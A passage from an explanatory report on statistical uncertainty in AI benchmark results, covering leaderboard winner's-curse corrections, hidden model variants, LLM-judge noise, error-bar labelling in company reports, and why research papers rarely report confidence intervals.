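5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

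Step 3 simulates the winner's curse with known true scores by treating the original 500 tasks as the whole population. The difference therefore measures how much luck in the draw inflated the new winner's score. Repeating the calculation for each lower place gives an adjustment for every position.

Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains addresses a weakness of the ordinary bootstrap. Two equally good entries will usually have slightly different observed scores, and in full-size redraws that chance gap counts as real, so the entries swap places too rarely. With fewer tasks, the noise in each redraw is large compared with chance gaps but, on a large enough benchmark, still small compared with real ones.

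For the two leaders, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which lowers 79.2% to 78.3%. (Tied entries share an adjustment, which is apparently why this is smaller than the 1.12 points that Xu and colleagues report for first place alone.)

The re-ranking also shows that first place was insecure. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues computed a range of ranks containing at least 80% of its redraws. This range was 1 to 6 for both leaders and 1 to 7 for the third-placed entry.

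They then grouped entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they added each entry to the current tier if at least one rank fell within its range and the ranges of all the entries already there. Thirteen of the 173 entries were in the top tier, and all of their ranges included rank 6.

That tier has 13 entries with 80% ranges, 24 with 95% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges, so the usual 95% standard would nearly double it. But 13 may also be too high, because scores on 268 tasks are about 1.4 times as noisy as scores on 500, and a full-size redraw might separate some of these entries from the leaders. The number is best read as a rough estimate of how many entries had a plausible claim to the top.

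### Thirteen records in one year

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that.

This is good evidence that many announced records were too small to establish a new best model, but it doesn't identify which ones. The inflation of 0.9 points applies to the leaders of February 2026 and would have been different when other entries competed. The previous record holder's score was inflated too, so part of the inflation cancels when the two records are compared. A paired comparison of each new leader with its predecessor on the same 500 tasks would be a more direct check.

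The year's overall progress is clear. The median increase was 0.8 points, so at least seven of the increases were 0.8 points or more, and together they raised the record by at least 5.6 points.

Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to 14 benchmarks from five families. The first-place score fell by more than one point on seven, and the top tier had more than one model on 12. The table shows six of the 14 benchmarks.

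| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | After correction | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

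The two tests with only 50 tasks needed the largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom is also a small test, but its leader was alone in the top tier, so luck had less influence on which model came first. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as it does for a standard error.

### What the correction assumes and how well it works

The method treats tasks as independent draws from one population and the list of models as fixed. It allows the models' results to be correlated across tasks to any degree, because each redraw keeps all the models' results on a task together.

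Tasks from the same code repository may resemble each other, which would violate the assumption of independence. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried redrawing tasks with the mix of repositories fixed, and redrawing whole repositories. The correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified was 1.12 points with ordinary redraws, 1.20 with a fixed mix and 1.16 with whole repositories. On some other benchmarks, such as Tau2 Telecom, the correction depended more on the redrawing method.

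The mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues relies on a stronger assumption, which they describe as an idealization: models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with a clear gap between groups. They acknowledge that when real differences are about as large as the noise, the method may leave some inflation in place or remove too much. Differences between the top models on a leaderboard are often about this size, so the practical checks matter more than the proof.

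In one check, they randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They used one half to rank the models and estimate the correction, and the other half to score whichever model had come first. The second half played no part in choosing the winner, so that choice didn't inflate the winner's score on it. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's first-half score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. The errors would be smaller on a full benchmark, because using half the tasks produces about 1.4 times the inflation.

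The other check used 100 simulated benchmarks, modeled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true abilities were known. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the excess to 0.21 points (standard error 0.15).

The correction removes most of the average bias but improves the accuracy of any one score much less. In the simulation, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The remaining error is larger than the adjustment from 79.2% to 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so the adjusted score is less biased but still imprecise.

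### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

The correction by Xu and colleagues accounts only for the entries on the list. A company can also test several versions of a model in private and submit the best one, and the public sees only that version's score. The winner's curse then applies twice, once in the company's choice of version and again in the public ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, documented that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete in head-to-head votes, then released the best. Yang and Chen cite this number as a reference point for the Open LLM Leaderboard, where nobody knows how many variants providers tried.

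Private testing inflates a score less when the variants are similar. If they give nearly identical answers, their scores will be close, so picking the highest adds little. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 27 variants are all exactly as good as a rival model, and each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, about what Yang and Chen measured between providers.

| Correlation between variants' scores | Average inflation of the best score (standard errors) | Chance that the best variant "significantly" beats the rival |
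|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 0.56 | 1.3 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% |

The last column uses the ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. Even when the variants are very similar, a false win is three times as likely as it should be.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard fix, divides the 5% threshold by the number of variants tried. It works however similar the variants are, but it is too strict when they are alike, and outsiders don't know how many were tried. Yang and Chen instead calculated the largest number of hidden variants at which each published gap would still be significant, for each possible level of similarity among the variants. This doesn't estimate how many variants a provider tried or imply that it tried any.

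The three claims that passed the uncorrected test differed a good deal in strength:

- The first-placed model's lead, with a z of 2.61, could withstand 13 hidden variants if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.42, and 17 if the minimum was 0.56. Yang and Chen use these two values as illustrations, not as estimates for any provider's hidden variants. To withstand 27, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.
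- The second-placed model's lead, with a z of 3.26, survived a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. Yang and Chen's own method gave no verdict at a correlation of 0.56, because the model was too similar to its rival for the method's assumptions to hold.
- The third-placed model's lead, with a z of 1.81, was no longer significant if the provider had tried three or more variants.

For the other 391 claims, hidden variants make no difference to the verdict, since the gaps were too small to begin with.

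Pooling questions from different tests can make model variants look more similar than their leaderboard scores are. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and the mathematics test GSM8K (1,319 questions). Pooled over all the questions, the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two accuracies gives each test equal weight, so the smaller test, GSM8K, accounted for 91% of the noise. The correlation on GSM8K was only 0.40, and the correlation of the variants' average scores was 0.46. Using 0.90 would have greatly underestimated the effect of choosing the best variant.

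That figure depends on what counts as a new test. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects from MMLU's 57 instead of single questions, MMLU became the noisier benchmark and the correlation of the average scores rose to 0.92. The third-placed model's lead on the leaderboard also failed even the uncorrected significance test, which leaves two supported claims instead of three.

Leaderboard operators could ask providers to declare how many variants they tried. A stronger safeguard is to score the submitted model on new questions that were not used to choose it, because that score is unbiased no matter how many variants the provider tried.

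### Rankings scored by a language model

Rankings of chat models often rely on an LLM judge, which could add noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much of the uncertainty in such rankings comes from the judge and how much from the choice of prompts. Ten models answered the prompts of two popular benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805), and a judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro at a temperature of zero, judged every answer ten times.

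Two runs of the judge on the same answer gave different verdicts about 5% of the time. Most answers got the same verdict in all ten runs, and the changes were concentrated in about one answer in eight. These changes largely averaged out over hundreds of prompts. In every run, the same model ranked first and the same models made up the top three and the top five.

To find out which neighboring models the ranking could separate, Ayyagari redrew the prompts with replacement 20,000 times, each time picking one of the ten verdicts at random for each redrawn prompt. Ayyagari counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the redraws. Repeating the calculation with only one source of noise, either the choice of prompts or the choice of verdicts, shows how much each contributes.

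| Source of noise | Unresolved neighbors, Arena-Hard | Unresolved neighbors, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reruns only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Choice of prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Adding judge noise to prompt noise left the counts unchanged, partly because a small independent error adds little to a larger one. If the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 2 points and the judge contributes 0.7, the total is only 2.1 points. Also, most of the pairs that judge noise alone could leave unresolved were so close that prompt noise already left them unresolved. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise added at most one unresolved pair. Using more prompts would therefore have helped far more than making the judge perfectly consistent, which would have made very little difference.

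Far more neighboring models could be told apart here than on the Open LLM Leaderboard, even though the benchmarks were much smaller. Ayyagari chose ten models with a wide range of ability, so many gaps were large, and notes that a group of models closer in ability would have more pairs that could not be told apart.

Changing the judge had a bigger effect than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders. Gemini was the only one of four judges to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which looks like a bias toward its own answers. But the experiment cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, and judges may have penalized the incomplete ones differently, so the disagreement could be smaller for complete answers. Redrawing prompts can't reveal a judge's bias, and correcting it requires human ratings.

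### Error bars in company reports

When a company announces a model, its benchmark scores usually appear in a chart or table beside those of rivals. The chart may have no error bars, bars of one standard error, or 95% confidence intervals. For a score of 79.2% on 500 independent tasks, they would look like this:

| Display | Range the reader sees | Share of such ranges that contain the true score |
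|---|---|---|
| No error bar | 79.2 | Not stated |
| One standard error | 77.4 to 81.0 | About 68% |
| 95% confidence interval | 75.6 to 82.8 | About 95% |

These shares apply to a model chosen in advance. For one that a reader picks out because it came first, they are lower.

Many results still appear as bare averages, but in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo gives examples from 2026 that include some indication of uncertainty. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus one standard error. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also showed standard errors in its interactive charts but labeled them as such in only two views of the data. Scale AI, which runs its own leaderboards, printed a "±" without saying what it measured, and its full leaderboard called it only a "range". The only report Arawjo found with 95%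 confidence intervals came from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its bars were clearly labeled but so faint that readers could easily miss them.

One researcher came across these examples, so they can't show how common each display is. But they show that readers can't assume two companies' error bars mean the same thing. A company that shows bars of one standard error will look more certain than one that shows 95% intervals, even if its evidence is no better.

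Arawjo quotes a note on Anthropic's recent results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." It is unclear from the note whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. "Within problems" suggests that Anthropic resampled the repeated attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars cover only run-to-run variance and would be too short for a claim about new problems.

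In its September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also describes the model's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but "within error bars". This is more cautious than presenting the small gap as a decline. An interval for the difference would also show how large a decline is consistent with the data.

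Independent testers don't always give more detail. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many companies, summarizes the results on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* as a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index and first place among 74 models. Neither number in the summary has an interval, although the winner's curse affects claims like first place among 74.

Better labels would only partly fix comparisons between companies. According to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 averaged most of its own scores over five trials but took competitors' scores from their own reports. Five trials reduce run-to-run variance in Anthropic's scores but don't enlarge the set of questions. Copying a competitor's average, as with copied BLEU scores in translation papers, rules out a paired comparison, and readers have to trust that both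 companies ran the test the same way.

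## Why most papers stop at averages

None of the surveys in the earlier sections asked authors why they left out error bars, so we have to infer the reasons from how evaluations work, the rules and tools researchers use, and what researchers write about their own field. We start with what each kind of error bar requires.

| Statistic | Data it requires | Extra cost after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one system's average | That system's score on each prompt | Seconds of computing |
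| Paired interval for the gap between two systems | Both systems' scores on the same prompts | Seconds, if the rival's scores are available |
| Run-to-run variance | Several outputs per prompt | A full evaluation for each extra run |
| Variance between training runs | Several trained models per method | Training and evaluating each extra model |

### What computing costs explain

Repeating a modern evaluation can be expensive. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, as models take on longer tasks and write more reasoning. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tells authors they may omit error bars for a good reason, such as computing them being too expensive.

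This explains missing repeat runs much better than missing intervals. A laptop can bootstrap 500 saved scores 10,000 times, which takes five million random draws, in about a second. Chandrahas designed evalci, a package for these calculations, to run on a laptop with no graphics processor.

Most of the 445 benchmark papers used right-or-wrong scores, for which a confidence interval takes little work or computing, but only 16.0% of the papers reported any uncertainty or test. This suggests that the work and computing required are not the main obstacle.

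Some authors may believe that every error bar requires repeated runs. The only example of an error bar in the 2021 NeurIPS checklist was the variation between runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). An author who took this example as the definition would conclude that a single run can't have an error bar. This is a guess, but it would explain why authors say they omitted error bars because they take too much computing, when calculating one from a single run takes almost none.

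### Data that authors don't have

Companies often publish only an average, which rules out a paired comparison. Chandrahas couldn't run one for the nine models on MMLU because the results for individual questions weren't public. Instead, Chandrahas created lists of right and wrong answers that matched each model's accuracy and ran an unpaired test. The three gaps between models next to each other in the ranking that were not significant all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, 89.9% to 89.1%.

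We can estimate how much the missing data mattered. If the two models' answers are independent, this gap has a standard error of 0.37 points and equals 2.2 standard errors. If the answers have a correlation of 0.5, about what Yang and Chen measured between providers on another leaderboard, the standard error falls to 0.26 and the gap equals 3.1 standard errors. Measured in standard errors, the other two gaps would grow by the same factor, and all three would be significant even after correction.

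Published averages may also come from incompatible evaluations. Masters and colleagues describe two programs that gave the same model, LLaMA-65B, scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because they formatted prompts and extracted answers differently. That gap is 14.9 points, while the sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.4 points. Neither set of results included the prompts and outputs, so nobody else could rescore them under one set of rules.

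Missing data are therefore a well-documented obstacle to paired tests against other groups' systems, as with the copied scores in translation papers, but authors can still give a confidence interval for their own system.

Some commercial models are available only through an interface that doesn't let users set the random seed. Researchers can't reproduce a run of these models exactly, but they can still measure how much runs vary by sending the same prompts again and comparing the scores. Fixing the seed would hide some of that variation. A more serious problem is that the company may update the model between runs, which mixes a real change with random variation. There is no direct evidence that authors omit error bars for either reason.

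### Training and software

Many researchers probably don't know which method to use. Computer science students often take a course in probability, but many learn little statistics for data analysis, according to the blog post *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022). A third of the 2017 ACL papers that used a significance test did not name the test. Arawjo found that even researchers in language processing seemed unaware of prediction-powered inference, the method for correcting judge scores. A search for the method's name in a large computing library returned only ten results.

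This explanation is most convincing for BLEU, five-point ratings and LLM judges, where the textbook formula fails or is hard to justify. It is less convincing for plain accuracy, since introductory textbooks explain how to compute its standard error.

Evaluation software often doesn't help researchers report uncertainty. Arawjo reviewed tools for small evaluations and found that almost none quantify it. One tool, LLM Comparator, displays 95% intervals without describing how it computes them. Two commercial tools, Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty at the time, and Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars. Chandrahas argues that most authors skipped tests because they had to program them by hand. That is plausible, but Chandrahas gives no data and has a package that solves this problem.

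The share of machine translation papers using a significance test fell sharply after 2016, although the paired bootstrap had not become harder to program. This suggests that neither a lack of software nor a lack of training fully explains why papers omit tests. The field may have attracted many newcomers with less statistical training, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### What authors gain from a bare average

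A researcher with a higher average can already claim a record. An interval will either support that claim or weaken it, so the researcher has little reason to risk adding one if reviewers accept the average alone.

De Wynter found a lower share of tests in papers that claimed record results, which is consistent with this, but the correlation doesn't show that authors deliberately avoid tests that might hurt them. These papers also gave fewer details of their experimental procedures, especially in 2024. De Wynter attributes such omissions to haste, since researchers are under pressure to keep up and reviewers are overloaded. Mei and colleagues concede that documentation takes time and that researchers may reasonably put speed first when models change quickly.

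Authors could also leave out intervals from habit, without considering whether the omission helps them. If most published tables contain only averages, new authors will copy that format and reviewers will see nothing missing. Habit would also explain why intervals are so rare even when they take only a second to compute. If habit is the cause, intervals should be much more common in fields where researchers expect a "±" in tables, even if those researchers know no more statistics.

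### A field where most papers report a spread

Graph machine learning appears to be such a field. Its researchers train models on networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers that reported standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

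The counting rule was lenient, because a paper qualified if more than 30% of its extracted results had a standard deviation. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, the software correctly extracted only 63.9% of the results it should have found, though 99.2% of what it extracted was correct. Still, the survey of 445 language-model benchmark papers also seems to have counted papers that reported only a measure of spread, and just 16.0% qualified. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

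Ritzert doesn't investigate the cause of the rise. Part of it is probably that many graph datasets are small, so a group can train a model several times where a language-model developer would have the resources for only one run. Repeated training also produces a standard deviation without anyone having to choose a statistical test. Once most tables include standard deviations, a new paper without them looks incomplete.

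NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, while the share was rising, so the checklist may have contributed to the rise. But the share had stopped rising by the time NeurIPS expanded its question about error bars in 2023 and 2024. The papers also come from several conferences, so the timing is weak evidence about the effect of any one conference's rules.

A standard deviation across runs is not yet a test. Suppose a paper reports 81.0 ± 1.0 for a new method and 80.0 ± 1.0 for an old one:

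| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | p-value (Welch's t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The table entries are identical, but the conclusion depends on how many runs produced them. Some papers don't report that number, so Ritzert had to assume four runs for them when testing differences between published results. If every run used the same test data, neither p-value shows whether the advantage would hold on new data.

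Reporting standard deviations has also not prevented unfair comparisons. In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert analyzed, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper. On the molecular dataset Peptides-struct, a simple network from an older family of methods became the best model on record after other researchers tuned it properly. It had scored much lower in the original benchmark paper.

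The 67.1% is probably too high. Ritzert compared each result with the best earlier one, which may have been lucky, and did not correct for the large number of comparisons. If neither result had a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. But some gaps were large. For 38.5% of the weak results, using the best published score instead would have closed at least half the distance to the record. Adding a small error bar to a badly tuned baseline would make the new method's advantage look more reliable than it is.

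### Conference checklists

NeurIPS (2021) developed its checklist with input from dozens of researchers and drew on earlier reproducibility and ethics checklists. The original question about error bars was a single line, according to *standard error of what now*, a critical blog post (Recht, 2025). In 2023 the organizers added "other information about the statistical significance" of the experiments to the question, and in 2024 they added a paragraph of instructions.

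The 2026 version keeps those instructions. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. They can answer yes if at least their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Including these details would fix many of the labeling problems in company charts.

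The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires authors to complete the checklist, but they don't have to report error bars. They can answer "no" with a proper justification, and this is generally not a reason for rejection. Reviewers may also ignore the answers. The checklist is one factor in their evaluation, according to its instructions, while the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track only invite reviewers to use it.

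The ACL's conferences have similar rules. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* includes a question about error bars or other descriptive statistics, and about whether each result is a maximum, an average or a single run. It suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals for accuracy, which can be computed from a single run. Submissions that systematically lack answers or justifications face rejection without review, but a justified "no" does not count against a paper. An author can therefore comply by labeling a score as a single run and explaining why it has no error bar.

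The ACL checklist's questions on human ratings cover the raters' instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and background, as well as ethics review, but not sample size or uncertainty. This could be one reason Mei and colleagues found so few papers that reported uncertainty in their ratings.

But their survey also shows that including a question in a checklist doesn't guarantee that the answer appears in the paper. Only 29% of the papers mentioned pay, and 11% mentioned whether the study needed ethics review, although the ACL checklist covers both. Some of these omissions are reasonable, for example when the authors did the rating themselves. Some authors may have given the information in the submission form, which the survey didn't cover. Mei and colleagues think a more general problem is that authors fill in checklists without outside checks, and that reviewers rarely audit the answers.

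De Wynter is more optimistic about checklists. The share of papers with a limitations section rose by about 40% between 2021 and 2022, when the ACL's conferences began to require one, and has stayed steady since. De Wynter concludes that these requirements help, but did not compare papers from different conferences, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the rise.

This evidence supports mandatory sections more than optional statistics. Reviewers can easily see when a limitations section is missing, and authors can write one without collecting new data or risking their main result. Conference checklists also covered statistical tests, but de Wynter found that the share of papers reporting them fell between 2023 and 2024. De Wynter still recommends including tests on reviewers' checklists, arguing that authors tend to add what they expect reviewers to ask for, but would not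 require them because not every paper needs one.

NeurIPS called its checklist experimental when introducing it, but as Recht points out, there was no control group. The conference already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so it could study the checklist's effect better by randomly choosing which reviewers have to check the answer about error bars. It could then compare how many papers in each group include error bars in their final versions.

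### Official guidance and new software

In February 2026, NIST published a report by Keller and colleagues, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Its main example is the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability a and the question's easiness e:

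log(p / (1 − p)) = a + e

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with an easiness of 0 and a 50% chance with an easiness of −1. The evaluator treats the easiness values as a sample from a larger population of questions. If the system answers each question several times, the evaluator can use the statistical model to separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

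*We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* summarizes the NIST report's finding that evaluators who do report confidence intervals often use a method that doesn't fit the kind of accuracy they want to estimate. The summary lists the mixed model as suitable when there are many systems and the benchmark is not very large. Arawjo notes that the report covers only right-or-wrong scores and acknowledges that very small benchmarks are a problem for any method of this type.

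NIST also drafted AI 800-2, a broader guide to automated benchmark evaluations. It describes voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Arawjo writes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would report confidence intervals and reduce errors from LLM judges. But these guidelines don't specify which methods to use for small samples or judge scores, where the usual methods are least reliable.

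Software can automate that choice. Evalci needs only a table with a row for each item and columns for the item, the model and the score, and it can read such tables from two widely used evaluation programs. It returns a sentence with the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. Arawjo's package, evalstats, takes a similar table and selects a method based on the type of score and the sample size. It does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items.

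The packages don't always use the same method. For a paired comparison, evalci computes a bootstrap interval, which was too narrow on small tests in Arawjo's simulations. A researcher with 30 prompts could get a noticeably different interval from each package.

Neither package can correct for missing rows. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score, and many dropped failures without showing a count. Suppose a system attempts 500 tasks, crashes on 40 and solves 322 of the others. Dropping the crashes gives a score of 70.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65.8% to 74.2%. Counting them as failures gives 64.4%, which is outside that interval.

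It is too early to tell whether the 2026 guidance and packages have changed what researchers report. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo reports seeing more error bars from AI companies within one month, but this is one person's impression from social media. The surveys of published papers mostly cover work from before 2026. Repeating one of them with the same coding rules in a year or two would give much better evidence.

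### The case against routine significance testing

Some researchers think that papers would not improve much if every author ran a significance test. Recht calls statistics a set of arbitrary rules for approving things. He accepts that regulators need such rules for drugs but says nobody has shown that the rules improve machine learning papers. He adds that major advances, such as the attention mechanism in today's language models, came from intuition rather than statistical tests. For a mathematics exam with 15 questions, he would just read the answers, since solving even one question may be interesting.

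Recht is right about claims that something is possible, because one correct solution proves them. But it can't settle a comparison between models. Suppose one model solves nine of the 15 problems and another solves seven. Reading the answers may show why each model made its mistakes, but not which would solve more problems on the next exam. The gap is 13 percentage points, and its unpaired standard error is about 18.

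The history of successful ideas is also weak evidence against error bars. Many groups tried attention on many tasks, which tested it far more thoroughly than a p-value in the original paper could have, but most new methods are never tested that widely. The history also leaves out the time people spent on gains that later disappeared, such as the one claimed for Open-RS.

A stronger objection is that significance tests encourage yes-or-no thinking. Suppose two groups test the same method on different sets of 500 prompts, each with a standard error of 1.7 points:

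| Group | Gain (points) | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 0.046 | 0.1 to 6.7 |
| B | 3.2 | 0.060 | −0.1 to 6.5 |

A reader who looks only for significance will think the groups disagree, but the confidence intervals clearly show that their results are almost identical.

But people can misuse an interval in the same way if they only check whether it includes zero. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that there are good reasons not to care about an interval's exact endpoints. He considers the NeurIPS checklist far too bureaucratic and its focus on significance a mistake, but he disagrees with Recht's view of statistics as a whole. He argues that language models could still benefit from new statistical foundations, even though they succeeded without them, and that a bad checklist is no argument against statistics.

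Multiple comparisons are a problem for both tests and intervals. A paper that compares one new method with four rivals on six datasets makes 24 comparisons. If all the methods are equally good and the comparisons are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level, and the same chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the true difference. A Bonferroni correction would keep the chance of any miss below 5%, but would make each interval about 57% wider. Evalstats applies such a correction automatically when it compares several systems.

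Requiring significant results could make the literature less reliable. Researchers could try different prompts, datasets or settings until a result passes and then report only that one, which is called p-hacking. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML* (2025), based on a talk at an AI ethics conference, draws a parallel between p-hacking in statistics and in machine learning. Each attempt makes a false win more likely, as does testing private variants of a model on a leaderboard, and a confidence interval from the chosen attempt would be just as misleading. Reporting the number of attempts, or fixing the analysis in advance, addresses the problem more directly.

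These objections apply much more strongly to requiring significance for publication than to reporting uncertainty. Neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL checklist requires a p-value, and both accept confidence intervals. Arawjo prefers to emphasize intervals and effect sizes, and evalstats lets users turn off p-values, which it includes because many researchers and conferences expect them.

A confidence interval is most useful when the researcher has decided how large a difference would matter. If a company would switch systems only for a gain of at least 2 points, an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 points is a good reason not to switch, even though the gain is statistically significant. With an interval of −1 to 7 points, the gain is not significant, but it could still be large enough to justify a bigger test.

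In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) does support one requirement, namely stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. If these norms included each system's score on every prompt, readers could calculate the intervals themselves and run the paired tests that are now impossible. For two systems and 500 prompts, the file would contain 1,000 numbers.
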